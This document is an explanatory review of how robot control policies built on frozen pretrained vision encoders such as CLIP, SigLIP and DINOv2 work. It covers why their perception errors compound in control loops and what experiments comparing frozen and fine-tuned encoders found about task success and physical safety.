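# Safety risks of robot policies built on frozen pretrained vision features

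## How a robot acts on features from a frozen vision model

A robot's policy maps what the robot senses to what it does. In many current robots, the policy has two parts: an encoder, which is a neural network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers called features, and a policy head, usually a much smaller network, which turns the features into actions. Engineers take an encoder that a laboratory has pretrained on internet images and train the policy head on data from their own robot. The encoder is frozen if they leave it unchanged during this training, and fine-tuned if they train it further on the robot's data.

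Freezing is attractive partly because robot data take a lot of time and equipment to collect. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) note that the RT-1 project needed 13 robots and 17 months to record roughly 130,000 demonstrations. Vision encoders, by contrast, learn from hundreds of millions of web images. The drawback is that the robot's movements then depend on a network trained without data from the robot or its task. If the features are wrong or incomplete, the policy head still computes its actions from them.

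### One camera frame, step by step

Let o be the camera image at one moment. The encoder f computes the features z = f(o), either one vector for the whole image or one vector per patch, a patch being a small square of the image. The policy head g then computes an action from the features, the robot's state s and the instruction ℓ:

a = g(z, s, ℓ)

The state s is proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joint positions and gripper state. Motor controllers carry out the action a, which moves the arm and perhaps some objects. The camera then records the next image, which shows the consequences of a, and the computation starts again.

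Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) built a very simple version of this loop in *R3M*. Their frozen encoder outputs one vector per image, and a two-layer network maps that vector, with the joint readings appended, to an action. They trained a separate two-layer network for each task, so the network needs no instruction specifying the task.

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that is built from a pretrained vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into actions. In a VLA, a language model sits between the vision encoder and the policy head. In GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, the image passes through 24 blocks of a vision encoder and then 16 layers of a language model, which combines it with the instruction. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* describes how the policy head then refines random noise into motor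 commands, running four times by default. Engineers can freeze the encoder, the language model, both or neither, so "frozen backbone" can mean either or both, and readers need to check which.

A robot usually makes more than one movement based on a single image. In *GR00T N1* (2025), where NVIDIA fine-tuned the encoder, the vision-language part runs 10 times per second and the model outputs 120 motor actions per second, or about twelve actions per run. *SmolVLA* (2025) presents a compact VLA that outputs a chunk of future actions at once. In the configuration that *ELMO* (2026) uses as a baseline, the encoder is frozen, the chunk has 50 steps, and the robot executes ten of them before it queries the policy again. If the policy misreads an image, the arm can move for ten steps before another image affects its motion.

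### Why robot data cannot correct the encoder

Engineers train most of these policy heads by behaviour cloning, that is, by copying the actions in recorded demonstrations. Suppose a human operator took action a* when the camera showed o. Nair and colleagues use the squared error, which with an instruction added reads

L(θ) = ‖a* − g(f(o), s, ℓ; θ)‖²

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy head. Training computes how L changes with θ and moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers L. The encoder has parameters too, call them φ. The chain rule would give a gradient for them, the product of the error, the sensitivity of g to its input z, and the sensitivity of f to φ. Freezing means that the training program never applies this gradient. After ten demonstrations or ten million, f returns exactly the same features for the same image.

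Robot data can still compensate for a poor encoder up to a point. If the features of a mug and a bowl differ only slightly, g can learn to amplify the difference, and it can learn to ignore features that do not help. But if two images require different actions and have the same features, g cannot tell them apart. For example, a cup's handle might point left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half, with the operator moving the gripper 3 cm left or right to match. If the encoder's output is the same for both orientations, g must also return the same output for both. The output with the lowest squared error is the average of the two movements, which is straight ahead and misses the handle both times.

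SmolVLA and the GR00T models replace this simple loss with flow matching, which trains the head to transform noise into one of the plausible action chunks. Such a head would go left or right at random and be correct half the time. More demonstrations help neither kind of head. The missing information must come from another source, such as a second camera, a force sensor, earlier frames or another encoder. *SmoLSTM* (2026) describes a policy that combines two frozen encoders with a recurrent memory. Only 40.4 million of its 320 million parameters are trainable.

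Images unlike any in the demonstrations also pose a problem. A difference between the conditions in the training data and those the robot meets in use is called a distribution shift. However strange the scene, the encoder converts the image into features and the head converts those features into an action, because the basic architecture has no output that means "unknown".

### CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

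Which information survives in z depends on what the encoder's pretraining rewarded. Three families of encoder recur in robotics.

OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, assembled the pairs by searching for 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. During training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and has to pick out the true pairings among the N × N possible ones. An image encoder and a text encoder each output a vector of length one, xᵢ for image i and yⱼ for caption j. For each image the loss is

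−log [ exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ]

with a learned scale t, and a mirror-image term covers each caption. The loss falls when the vector of an image lies close to that of its own caption and far from the others. Features therefore pay off when they help to tell captions apart. A photograph with the caption "a cup of tea on a desk" rewards features for cups, tea and desks. It offers little reward for the direction of the handle or the distance from the cup to the edge, both of which a gripper needs.

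SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, also learns from web images and their texts, using the WebLI dataset. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) replaced CLIP's choice among N captions with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image and caption match. This reduces the computation needed for large batches, but training still rewards the same kind of thing as CLIP's. Both methods also treat every caption from another image as wrong. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption "usually noisy and imperfect". For example, if a batch contains two photographs of nearly identical mugs, the caption of one may fit both. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that is better at locating things within an image.

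Meta's DINOv2 uses no text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, argue that captions only approximate what an image contains and that training on them may miss pixel-level detail. They started from 1.2 billion unique web images and kept those that resembled images in existing curated collections, such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks, for a final set of 142 million. They trained two copies of the network, a student and a teacher that is a running average of past versions of the student. The student has to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image and for patches that are masked in the student's input. The crop task rewards features that stay the same when the framing changes, while the patch task rewards local detail and layout. DINOv2 doesn't link its features to words, so a robot that follows instructions needs another component to do so. *DINOv3* (Siméoni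 and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a medical ultrasound benchmark that includes DINOv3, the model's pretraining set holds 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

Features that work well for recognition can work poorly for control. A recognition system should label a mug correctly from any angle, but a robot needs the mug's angle to grasp it. Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, tested a related conflict with frozen encoders. They pretrained the encoders with MoCo, which, like DINOv2, learns by matching altered versions of the same image, and they varied the alterations. Encoders trained only with colour changes did worse in three of four control domains, while those trained only with crops did best on average. The researchers also found that early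 layers, which hold finer visual detail, are better for precise movement, while late layers are better for navigating to a goal shown in an image.

The choice of pretraining images also matters. Nair and colleagues pretrained on video of people at work because web photographs tend to show a single object rather than someone handling several. An inherited bias is a systematic error or preference that comes from the encoder's pretraining rather than the robot's data. A frozen encoder keeps this bias because its weights don't change while the policy is trained.

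### From navigation to vision-language-action models

Robotics borrowed these encoders soon after their release. Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021), in *Simple but Effective*, put a frozen CLIP encoder into simulated robots that had to find objects in homes. The encoder turned each image into a 7 × 7 grid of features, and a small recurrent network chose among six actions, such as moving ahead or turning. On the RoboTHOR benchmark the robot reached its target in 47% of episodes, against 34% with a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Most of these heads learned by reinforcement learning, from trial and reward, and not by behaviour cloning. The encoder stayed fixed all the same. (Parisi and colleagues list this work under partly fine-tuned encoders, but Khandelwal and colleagues state plainly that the weights were frozen.)

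In 2022, Parisi and colleagues tested frozen pretrained encoders in simulated navigation, locomotion, dexterous-hand and kitchen tasks. Every encoder they tried beat a vision network trained from scratch on the same small set of demonstrations. In the three domains that required fine motor control, policies using the off-the-shelf encoders did not perform as well as policies given exact object positions from the simulator. Combining features from several layers closed that gap.

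Nair and colleagues released R3M in the same month, an encoder that others could download and use frozen. In 12 simulated manipulation tasks, it raised the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, by more than 20% over training from scratch and by more than 10% over CLIP. Using R3M, a real arm learned tasks such as folding a towel from 20 demonstrations, with an average success rate somewhat above 50%. The simulated figures are slightly inflated because the researchers tested each policy every 1,000 training steps and reported the best result.

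VLAs carried the idea further by importing an entire vision-language model. They also made the word "frozen" harder to interpret.

### Which current systems freeze the encoder

*SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) describes SmolVLA's vision-language model, including the SigLIP encoder, as frozen "to preserve its pre-trained knowledge", and the *ELMO* experiments also keep it frozen. Only the policy head (called the "action expert" in SmolVLA) and some small connecting layers are trained on robot data.

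For GR00T N1, NVIDIA froze the language model and fine-tuned everything else, including the SigLIP 2 vision encoder. In *GR00T N1.5* (2025), NVIDIA states that it kept the whole vision-language model frozen during both pretraining and fine-tuning, and credits this change and a simpler connection between the encoder and the language model with much better language following. But a user later published *GR00T N1.5 robocasa baseline*, which has the same architecture as NVIDIA's release, according to its model card. The card lists settings that train the vision encoder and freeze only the language model. A robot policy called GR00T N1.5 may therefore have either a frozen or a fine-tuned encoder.

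For the next version, NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) reports that the company unfroze the top four layers of the vision-language model during pretraining. Those layers presumably belong to the language model, which would leave the vision encoder frozen, but NVIDIA does not say so. NVIDIA's April announcement of N1.7 (2026) does not mention freezing, but users' model cards show that it is a setting they can change. The card for a two-armed robot based on *GR00T N1.7* lists the encoder and the language model as frozen, while *GR00T N1.7-3B Z1 Grasp Vision Fine-tune (V2)* turns on encoder training with a single option.

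Frozen encoders are also used outside the usual pairing of encoder and policy head. *DUET-DINO* (Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how a frozen encoder's features will change after a given movement. The robot samples 800 candidate action sequences and favours those whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. An encoder error here distorts both the robot's estimate of the present scene and its measure of distance to the goal. In self-driving research, *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes full fine-tuning of the encoder as common practice and proposes freezing it instead.

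| System | Vision encoder | Encoder during training on robot or driving data |
|---|---|---|
| *SmolVLA* | SigLIP | Frozen |
| *SmoLSTM* | SmolVLM's encoder and DINOv2 | Both frozen |
| *GR00T N1* | SigLIP 2 | Fine-tuned; language model frozen |
| GR00T N1.5 | SigLIP 2 | Frozen according to NVIDIA; fine-tuned in a user's published settings |
| GR00T N1.6 | Part of a Cosmos-2B variant | Not specified by NVIDIA; top four layers of the vision-language model trained |
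| GR00T N1.7 | Part of Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Frozen or fine-tuned, as the user chooses |
| DUET-DINO, by Nilavadi and colleagues | DINOv3 or V-JEPA 2 | Frozen |
| FROST-Drive, by Dong and colleagues | InternVL3's encoder | Frozen |

### Why small errors grow in a control loop

A robot's error changes what its camera records next, whereas an image classifier's error doesn't affect the next photograph. If the gripper stops a centimetre short and nudges a cup, the next image shows a tilted cup, which may not appear in any demonstration. The policy is then more likely to err again, and that error can take the robot further from anything it was trained on. Nair and colleagues describe this drift away from the situations the expert encountered as a well-studied failure of behaviour cloning.

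Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classical bound in 2010. Consider an episode of T steps in which each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (failure). Let ε be the average probability per step that the cloned policy deviates from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert visits. Then

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

The policy stays in the expert's situations until its first mistake, so the probability of any mistake during the episode is at most Tε. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, every remaining step fails, which adds at most T failed steps. The expected number of added failures is therefore at most T²ε.

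If a policy deviates once in a thousand steps and the arm makes ten decisions per second, a 10-second task has T = 100 steps, and the bound allows up to 0.001 × 100² = 10 extra failed steps. Doubling the task to 20 seconds quadruples this worst case to 40. With the same error rate, a classifier's expected mistakes would only double, from 0.1 on 100 unrelated photographs to 0.2 on 200.

This is an upper limit, and many robots do far better. If the arm can miss a cup, back off and try again, each mistake affects only a few steps and the total grows in proportion to T. Recovery depends on the task, however, since a robot can't undo a broken glass. The bound can also be too optimistic, because its ε is measured on situations the expert encountered, under the conditions of the demonstrations. A new lamp or a smudged lens can raise ε for every frame of the episode. Because a frozen encoder produces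 similar features for similar images, its errors tend to persist over many consecutive frames.

A standard remedy is DAgger, in which people let the policy act, record the correct action for the situations it reaches, and train it on the enlarged dataset. NVIDIA recommends DAgger for N1.6 when the model underperforms on real robots. It also warns that commands relative to the robot's current position tend to accumulate error when the dataset is small, but it gives no figures for either effect. With a frozen encoder, DAgger retrains only the policy head. It can teach the robot to recover from a tilted cup if the features of a tilted cup differ from those of an upright one.

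### The harms at issue

An error in the features becomes a safety problem when it leads to physical damage or to an action towards the wrong target. The arm, the gripper or a carried object can hit a person or something outside the task, for instance because the features misplace an edge. When the task involves contact, too much force can crush the object or injure a hand. The robot can also drop an object after a grasp that is slightly off. It can choose the wrong object or person, such as a bottle of cleaning fluid instead of a water bottle, or the wrong recipient for a handover. It can also fail to stop when a person enters its path or when the task has already gone wrong.

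The usual success rate is a poor measure of these harms. A trial counts as a success if the robot completes the task, whatever else happens, so an arm that hits a bystander's wrist and then delivers the cup scores the same as one that delivers it without hitting anyone.

In their documentation, developers leave much of the responsibility for safety to the user. NVIDIA warns in the model card for *GR00T N1 2B* that the model is neither tested nor intended for critical uses that depend on functional safety, meaning protective functions that must work correctly when something fails. NVIDIA leaves any necessary guardrails to the user. A year after N1, it presented N1.7 as ready for factories, with a commercial licence that permits production use in material handling, packaging and inspection.

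## What freezing the vision model preserves and what it costs

Freezing an encoder preserves both its useful features and its gaps. Fine-tuning can fill the gaps, but it can also damage features that the robot will need when conditions change. Freezing lowered one policy's success rate by 20 percentage points in familiar scenes and raised another's by up to 25 points in unfamiliar ones.

### A gripper three millimetres above a glass

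A policy head must treat two scenes alike if their features, joint readings and instruction are the same. This limit matters most when the arm is about to touch something, because a few millimetres then determine whether it should move or stop.

Suppose a gripper is descending towards the rim of a glass. In scene A the fingertips are 3 mm above the rim, and the demonstrator moves down 3 mm. In scene B the glass is 3 mm taller, so the fingertips already touch it and the demonstrator stops. The arm is at the same height in both scenes, so the joint readings are identical. If the features are identical too, and both scenes are equally common in the demonstrations, a head trained on squared error outputs the average, 1.5 mm down. The gripper then stops short of the rim in scene A and presses into the glass in scene B. If arm and glass together give way by 1 mm for every 20 newtons, the force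 is 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg object.

The next image has the same features, so the head repeats the command. If each command adds to the previous target, the force reaches 60 newtons after two steps and 90 after three, and keeps rising until a force limit stops the arm or the glass breaks. A flow-matching head would output either 0 or 3 mm at random. In scene B, half of its first steps would be harmless and the other half would immediately press with 60 newtons.

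Two scenes seldom have exactly equal features, so in practice the head can still separate them, but doing so makes it more sensitive to noise. Let δ be the distance between the features of the two scenes and Δ the difference between the actions they need. To produce both actions, the head's output must change at a rate of at least Δ/δ somewhere between the two. With Δ = 3 mm and δ = 0.01, that rate is 300 mm per unit of feature distance, so a disturbance of only 0.005 from flickering light or camera noise can shift the command by 1.5 mm.

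The camera accounts for part of the limit. Many encoders take images of 224 × 224 pixels. If such an image covers 50 cm of table, one pixel spans about 2.2 mm and a patch of 14 × 14 pixels spans 31 mm, so the 3 mm gap is little more than one pixel wide. Fine-tuning can make an encoder respond to a one-pixel difference, but it can't recover a difference the camera didn't record.

### The cost in success rate

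In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much freezing the vision encoder lowers a policy's success rate. They used CoRP, a small policy designed so that they could change one component at a time. It combines the smallest DINOv2 encoder with a small text encoder, a trained layer that compresses the 256 patch vectors of each camera image into 48, and a flow-matching head. They tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for a single arm, with 50 trials on each of 40 tasks. CoRP succeeded in 97.0% of trials with the encoder fine-tuned and 77.2% with it frozen. An encoder of the same design, trained from random weights together with the policy, reached 78.1%, so DINOv2's pretraining gave no advantage on this benchmark when the encoder stayed frozen.

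To find out why, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that predicts the demonstrator's next actions from a finished policy's visual features alone, for each policy. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in the actions that its predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average action scores 0. The probe scored 0.81 when the encoder was fine-tuned and 0.24 when it was frozen.

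A low R² means that a small network could not extract the actions, but the information may still be present. R² is also an unreliable guide to policy success, which matters when probes are used to select an encoder. The encoder that started from random weights scored 0.59, far above the frozen one, yet the two policies succeeded about equally often. A fine-tuned ResNet, an older type of encoder, scored 0.73 after pretraining on ImageNet, but its policy succeeded only 74.5% of the time.

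The training loss is more informative. Freezing raised it, so the frozen policy fitted even its own demonstrations less well, whereas a policy trained on too little data usually fits its demonstrations closely and fails elsewhere. However, Chen and colleagues used one random seed and one frozen encoder, and the test scenes resembled the demonstrations. They also list only the compression layer, a language adapter and the head as trained in the frozen version, so the text encoder may have been frozen too and may account for some of the loss.

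A much larger trainable network doesn't make up the difference. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned several vision-language models into robot policies by adding one input token and a small head, together less than 1% of the parameters. The policies received a single camera image and no joint readings. Calvin, a simulated benchmark, gives the policy five instructions in a row in a setting absent from its training data and scores it by the average number it completes. On SimplerEnv, the policy learns from recordings of a real arm and then controls a simulated copy.

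| Vision-language model | Calvin, encoder fine-tuned | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, encoder fine-tuned | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

Even with its vision encoder frozen, the 7B model had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the fully fine-tuned 3B model, yet it did worse. Freezing the language model's word embeddings made almost no difference, so the problem lies in the vision encoder. Each SimplerEnv figure comes from 96 trials and has a standard error of about five points or less, so losses of 21 to 42 points are too large to be due to chance.

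Zhang and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-VL 4B, to test whether frozen web-trained encoders do worse simply because simulated images are rare in their training data. Before building the policy, they trained the model to predict robot actions from real photographs in BridgeData V2, a collection of robot recordings. They kept the encoder frozen during this extra step in one version and trained it in the other. They then froze both encoders and trained the policies as usual. The policy whose encoder had been frozen throughout succeeded in 28.0% of trials, about the same as without the extra step (27.6%). The policy whose encoder had been trained in the extra step succeeded in 45.7%. Full fine-tuning without the extra step gave 56.3%.

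The extra step therefore recovered 18 of the 29 points lost to freezing, even though the encoder was frozen again during policy training. Since the step used only real photographs, the gain can't have come from adapting the encoder to simulated images. More likely, pretraining on images and text leaves out detail that control requires. A laboratory can add this detail once and then freeze the encoder, so readers who see "frozen" in a model's documentation need to know at which stage the developers froze it.

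Neither group counted collisions or measured contact forces. Their results show that freezing can make a robot fail more often, but not how much damage the robot does when it fails.

### When different stages of a task look alike

A single image often doesn't show how far a task has progressed. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, use the term temporal entanglement for the resulting problem, in which a frozen encoder gives nearly the same features to frames from different stages of a task, although they require different actions. They plotted the features of a pick-and-place demonstration in two dimensions. Frames in which the gripper had stopped to close its fingers formed a tight cluster because only a few pixels changed. Frames from the descent lay close to frames from the ascent because the main difference was the height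 of one small cube. Recordings from real robots gave similar plots.

Suppose the gripper is 5 cm above the table at step 40, when the demonstrator lowers it 1 cm, and again at step 90, when the demonstrator raises it 1 cm with the cube. If the features match at both steps and the joint readings barely differ, the output that minimizes squared error is close to zero movement, so the arm hovers.

The proposed fix gives the head a clock. Tsagkas and colleagues convert the step number t into a vector of sines and cosines,

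γ(t) = (sin ω₀t, cos ω₀t, sin ω₁t, cos ω₁t, …)

and append it to the features. The slow waves separate early steps from late ones, and the fast waves separate neighbouring steps. The encoder stays frozen. The researchers tested the method with 14 encoders on ten simulated tasks, using 25 demonstrations per task and a head of four layers. On a bin-picking task that had succeeded less than half the time, the clock raised success by 16.4%. It also worked better on average than giving the head the last three frames and the differences between their features, because those differences were often close to zero. Even encoders pretrained on video, such as R3M, improved.

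The clock counts steps rather than measuring progress, which is a weakness that matters for safety. If the gripper misses the cube or someone holds the arm back for two seconds, the count continues, and the head may start the lifting movement with an empty gripper. Tsagkas and colleagues expect problems in long tasks with several stages. They suggest that a separate planner could reset the count after each stage, but this would help only if the planner could tell that the stage had ended.

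Fine-tuning the encoder also reduces the entanglement. In CoRP, the fine-tuned encoder's features grouped frames by stage and ordered them from early to late more clearly than the frozen encoder's did. Some of the entanglement therefore comes from pretraining on still images and from freezing. The rest comes from having the policy act on one frame at a time, and would remain with any encoder.

### What fine-tuning can destroy

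The main argument for freezing is that robot datasets are narrow, so training on them can erase abilities that the demonstrations don't require. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) measured this loss in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy whose developers fine-tuned the encoder along with the rest of the model. The robot had to place a carrot on the board that showed a named symbol. The carrot lay where the arm could reliably grasp it, so most errors concerned the symbols. For comparison, the researchers showed the same scenes to the original vision-language model and asked where the symbol was.

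The original model was right about public-information signs, such as "no dogs allowed", in 62% of cases, and OpenVLA in 24%. For traffic signs the figures were 48% and 29%, and for weather icons 62% and 32%. Colours were the exception, at 69% for both models. Colour words are common in robot instructions, while traffic signs rarely appear in them. The comparison is imperfect because the original model answered questions and OpenVLA moved an arm. Still, a robot that must keep out of an area marked by a sign needs the kind of ability that declined here.

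Freezing the encoder, which seems an obvious way to prevent this, failed almost completely in the same experiments. The researchers trained OpenVLA further on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and tested it under 13 changes, including new objects, textures and starting positions. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The success rate ranged from 23% to 81% with the encoder trainable and from 1% to 5% with it frozen.

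Kachaev and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the fixed features and the later layers, which change during training. Missing information seems unlikely to be the only cause, since other frozen encoders support policies that succeed in most trials, and OpenVLA's encoder had already learned from robot data. The training procedure may also have contributed, so the result is weak evidence about frozen encoders in general.

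Their own remedy leaves the encoder trainable but adds a penalty. A separate frozen vision model, the teacher, computes features for each image patch, and training rewards the policy for keeping its internal features similar to the teacher's:

total loss = action loss − 0.2 × average similarity to the teacher

The penalty improved success in 12 of the 13 conditions, for example from 49% to 61% with new objects. In the remaining condition, where the researchers moved the object during the trial, success fell from 23% to 20%. The penalty worked better when applied to the middle layers of the language model than to the encoder. Much of the damage from fine-tuning therefore seems to arise in the layers after the encoder, which freezing the encoder does not protect.

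### Partial freezing and soft constraints

Several groups have looked for a compromise between freezing everything and freezing nothing. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first froze different parts of small policies that contain both a DINOv2 and a SigLIP encoder. On SimplerEnv, fully fine-tuned policies succeeded 13.5% of the time in familiar scenes and 8.9% of the time with new surroundings or objects. Freezing one or both encoders raised these rates by 7 to 17 and 7 to 25 percentage points respectively. Preserving DINOv2 helped more than preserving SigLIP, by about five points in unfamiliar scenes. Freezing the language model reduced success to nearly zero.

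One of their examples also shows a drawback of freezing. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate. When the whole model was fine-tuned, the arm went for a cabinet. When the vision encoders were frozen, it found and grasped the bowl but could not place it accurately, which the researchers attribute to poor depth perception. Both errors are dangerous when a robot works near people, since the first sends the arm somewhere unexpected and the second causes drops and hard contact.

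MAPS itself freezes nothing. It lets every layer learn but pulls some layers back towards their pretrained weights. If θ₀ are the pretrained weights of a layer and θ̃ the weights after an ordinary training step, MAPS applies a correction whenever the step conflicts with staying near θ₀:

θ = θ̃ − λₖ r (θ̃ − θ₀)

Here r is the fraction of the current distance from θ₀ that the latest step added. With λₖ = 1, the correction cancels the added distance. With λₖ = 0, the layer trains freely. The strength falls in a straight line from the first part of the model to the last:

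λₖ = λₘₐₓ (1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1))

With five parts and λₘₐₓ = 0.5, the strengths are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. DINOv2 has a strength of 0.5 and changes least. SigLIP is next at 0.375, and the last language layers, at 0, are free to adapt.

On SimplerEnv, MAPS raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 8.9% to 35.8%, a gain of 27 points. Simple freezing gained up to 25 points, so MAPS improved little on the best choice of frozen encoder there. Its advantage is that engineers don't have to find that choice, which differed between benchmarks. With two other policies, MAPS raised success in unfamiliar scenes by 8.4 and 1.5 points.

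Huang and colleagues also tested MAPS on a real Franka arm, using 600 demonstrations of four tasks. Under familiar conditions, the policy trained with MAPS succeeded in 29 of 40 trials, compared with 16 of 40 for full fine-tuning. With changed objects or positions, it succeeded in 21 of 40, compared with 9 of 40. The comparison didn't include a frozen policy, so it supports staying close to the pretrained weights but doesn't show whether engineers should freeze them.

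Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, used two encoders side by side. One stays frozen, the other learns from robot data, and the policy receives both sets of features:

z = [f_frozen(o), f_trained(o)]

In principle, pairing the frozen encoder with a trained one avoids the frozen encoder's information limit, because the trained encoder can supply the missing detail. Without other changes, this design raised OpenVLA's success in familiar simulated scenes from 35.0% to 55.6%. The researchers then also wrote the robot's actions as strings of digits and mixed ordinary image-and-text data into the training. With both changes in place, adding the frozen encoder raised success only from 78.2% to 78.5% in familiar scenes, and from 73.1% to 76.6% with new backgrounds, lighting and camera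 positions.

The large gain from the frozen encoder alone also deserves some suspicion. The unmodified OpenVLA unexpectedly scored lower in familiar scenes (35.0%) than in altered ones (52.4%), so the familiar baseline may be unusually low. On the laboratory's older graphics cards, the complete method took 2.3 seconds to compute one action, against 1.5 seconds for OpenVLA, and this delay makes a robot slower to react when someone reaches into its path.

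### Severe changes in simulated manipulation and driving

The clearest evidence in favour of freezing comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which the robot also trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practises on the predictions. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) replaced the vision network of one such system, DreamerV3, with CLIP or DINOv2. They froze the encoder, fine-tuned its last quarter, or fine-tuned all of it, and compared these versions with a vision network trained from scratch.

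One task was to pick up objects from a table. In familiar scenes, the network trained from scratch did best, and the pretrained encoders did better the more the researchers fine-tuned them. The table had looked the same throughout training. When the researchers gave it a darker wood texture, the policy with the network trained from scratch did worse than one that moves at random. Policies with fully fine-tuned encoders failed too. In both cases, the arm tended to turn its wrist camera away from the table. Policies with frozen or partly frozen encoders kept working. The best of them, which used a partly frozen DINOv2, lost 28% of its score.

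The other task was driving on a simulated four-lane highway among 40 vehicles, in rain, fog or darkness that training had not included. The score rewards distance and subtracts penalties for collisions and unnecessary steering. The policy trained from scratch lost 79% of its score under the milder changes and 87% under the severe ones. The policy with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%. Policies with fully fine-tuned encoders coped with the milder changes, but their scores fell sharply under the severe ones. Frozen CLIP performed poorly even in clear conditions, probably because its single vector per image holds little information about where things are.

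Partial fine-tuning gave the best score under the most severe change in three of four comparisons. Across the configurations tested, scores in familiar conditions did not predict scores under severe change, and the correlation was slightly negative. An engineer who selects a policy by its performance in the training environment could choose the one that performs worst when the weather changes. Jones and colleagues trained only three copies of each policy and did not report collisions separately, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

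In self-driving research, Dong and colleagues also argue for freezing, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. They predicted a car's path from camera images in a Waymo dataset that concentrates on rare situations. A frozen encoder from a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model did better than a more ordinary encoder that was fine-tuned. Because these were different encoders, the gain may come from the better encoder rather than from freezing. When they compared a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet with a fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned encoder did better.

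Their measure does take safety into account. People rated possible paths for each scene, and a predicted path earns full marks if it stays within a set distance of a highly rated one. Three seconds ahead, the tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road at 11 metres per second or more, and half that at walking speed. Beyond the tolerance, the score is multiplied by 0.1^(Δ − 1), where Δ is the error divided by the tolerance. An error of 1 metre sideways at walking speed gives Δ = 2 and leaves a tenth of the marks. However, the car never drives the predicted path, so the measure misses the errors that build up when each movement changes the next image.

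### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the experiments that compare freezing with fine-tuning most directly.

| Study | Training data | Test | Encoder fine-tuned | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated demonstrations, 40 tasks | Familiar scenes | 97.0% | 77.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real recordings | Simulated copy of the robot | 47–55% | 13–26% |
| Huang and colleagues | Real recordings of the tested tasks | Simulated copy, familiar scenes | 13.5% | About 20–31% |
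| Kachaev and colleagues | 1,400 simulated demonstrations | 13 changes | 23–81% | 1–5% |
| Jones and colleagues | Trial and reward in simulation | Severe weather while driving | Score collapsed | DINOv2 lost 33% of its score |

Test conditions explain part of the pattern. In familiar scenes a fine-tuned encoder can use any regularity in the robot data, including the grain of the table, but it then performs worse when the table changes. A mild change may not expose this weakness. An earlier study of model-based reinforcement learning found that frozen encoders generalised worse than networks trained from scratch, but it tested new colours and positions after training in which both had already varied. Jones and colleagues reproduced that result under mild changes and found the reverse under severe ones. The severity of the change can't be the whole explanation, though, because freezing also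 hurt performance on Calvin, where the test setting was new.

The contrast between Zhang and Huang is more puzzling because both used the same four SimplerEnv tasks and reached opposite conclusions. Their frozen policies performed about equally well, succeeding in roughly 13% to 31% of trials, but their fine-tuned policies succeeded about half the time in Zhang's study and in 13.5% of trials in Huang's. Huang and colleagues report that they trained only on recordings of the tested tasks and that their policy used a small language model. With less data and a weaker model, fine-tuning may do more harm than good. Whether freezing appears to help therefore depends heavily on how well the fine-tuned policy performed.

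The amount of robot data matters for a similar reason. Parisi and colleagues found that frozen encoders beat networks trained from scratch, but they had too few demonstrations to learn good features from. With the larger LIBERO dataset, an encoder that started from random weights caught up with frozen DINOv2. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind released DMC-VB, a benchmark of recordings of simulated walking and navigation with distracting backgrounds. They found that pretrained representations did not help policies learn from these recordings. Pretraining did help when recordings of skilled behaviour were scarce, but it used lower-quality recordings from the same simulator, so this is only indirect evidence about encoders trained on web images.

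How the policy head reads the features may matter more than its size. Zhang's policies with frozen vision models performed poorly despite having billions of trainable parameters. Tsagkas and colleagues added a trained attention layer that selects relevant patches from a frozen encoder, and policies with this layer succeeded more often in altered scenes than those with a deeper head and the same number of extra parameters.

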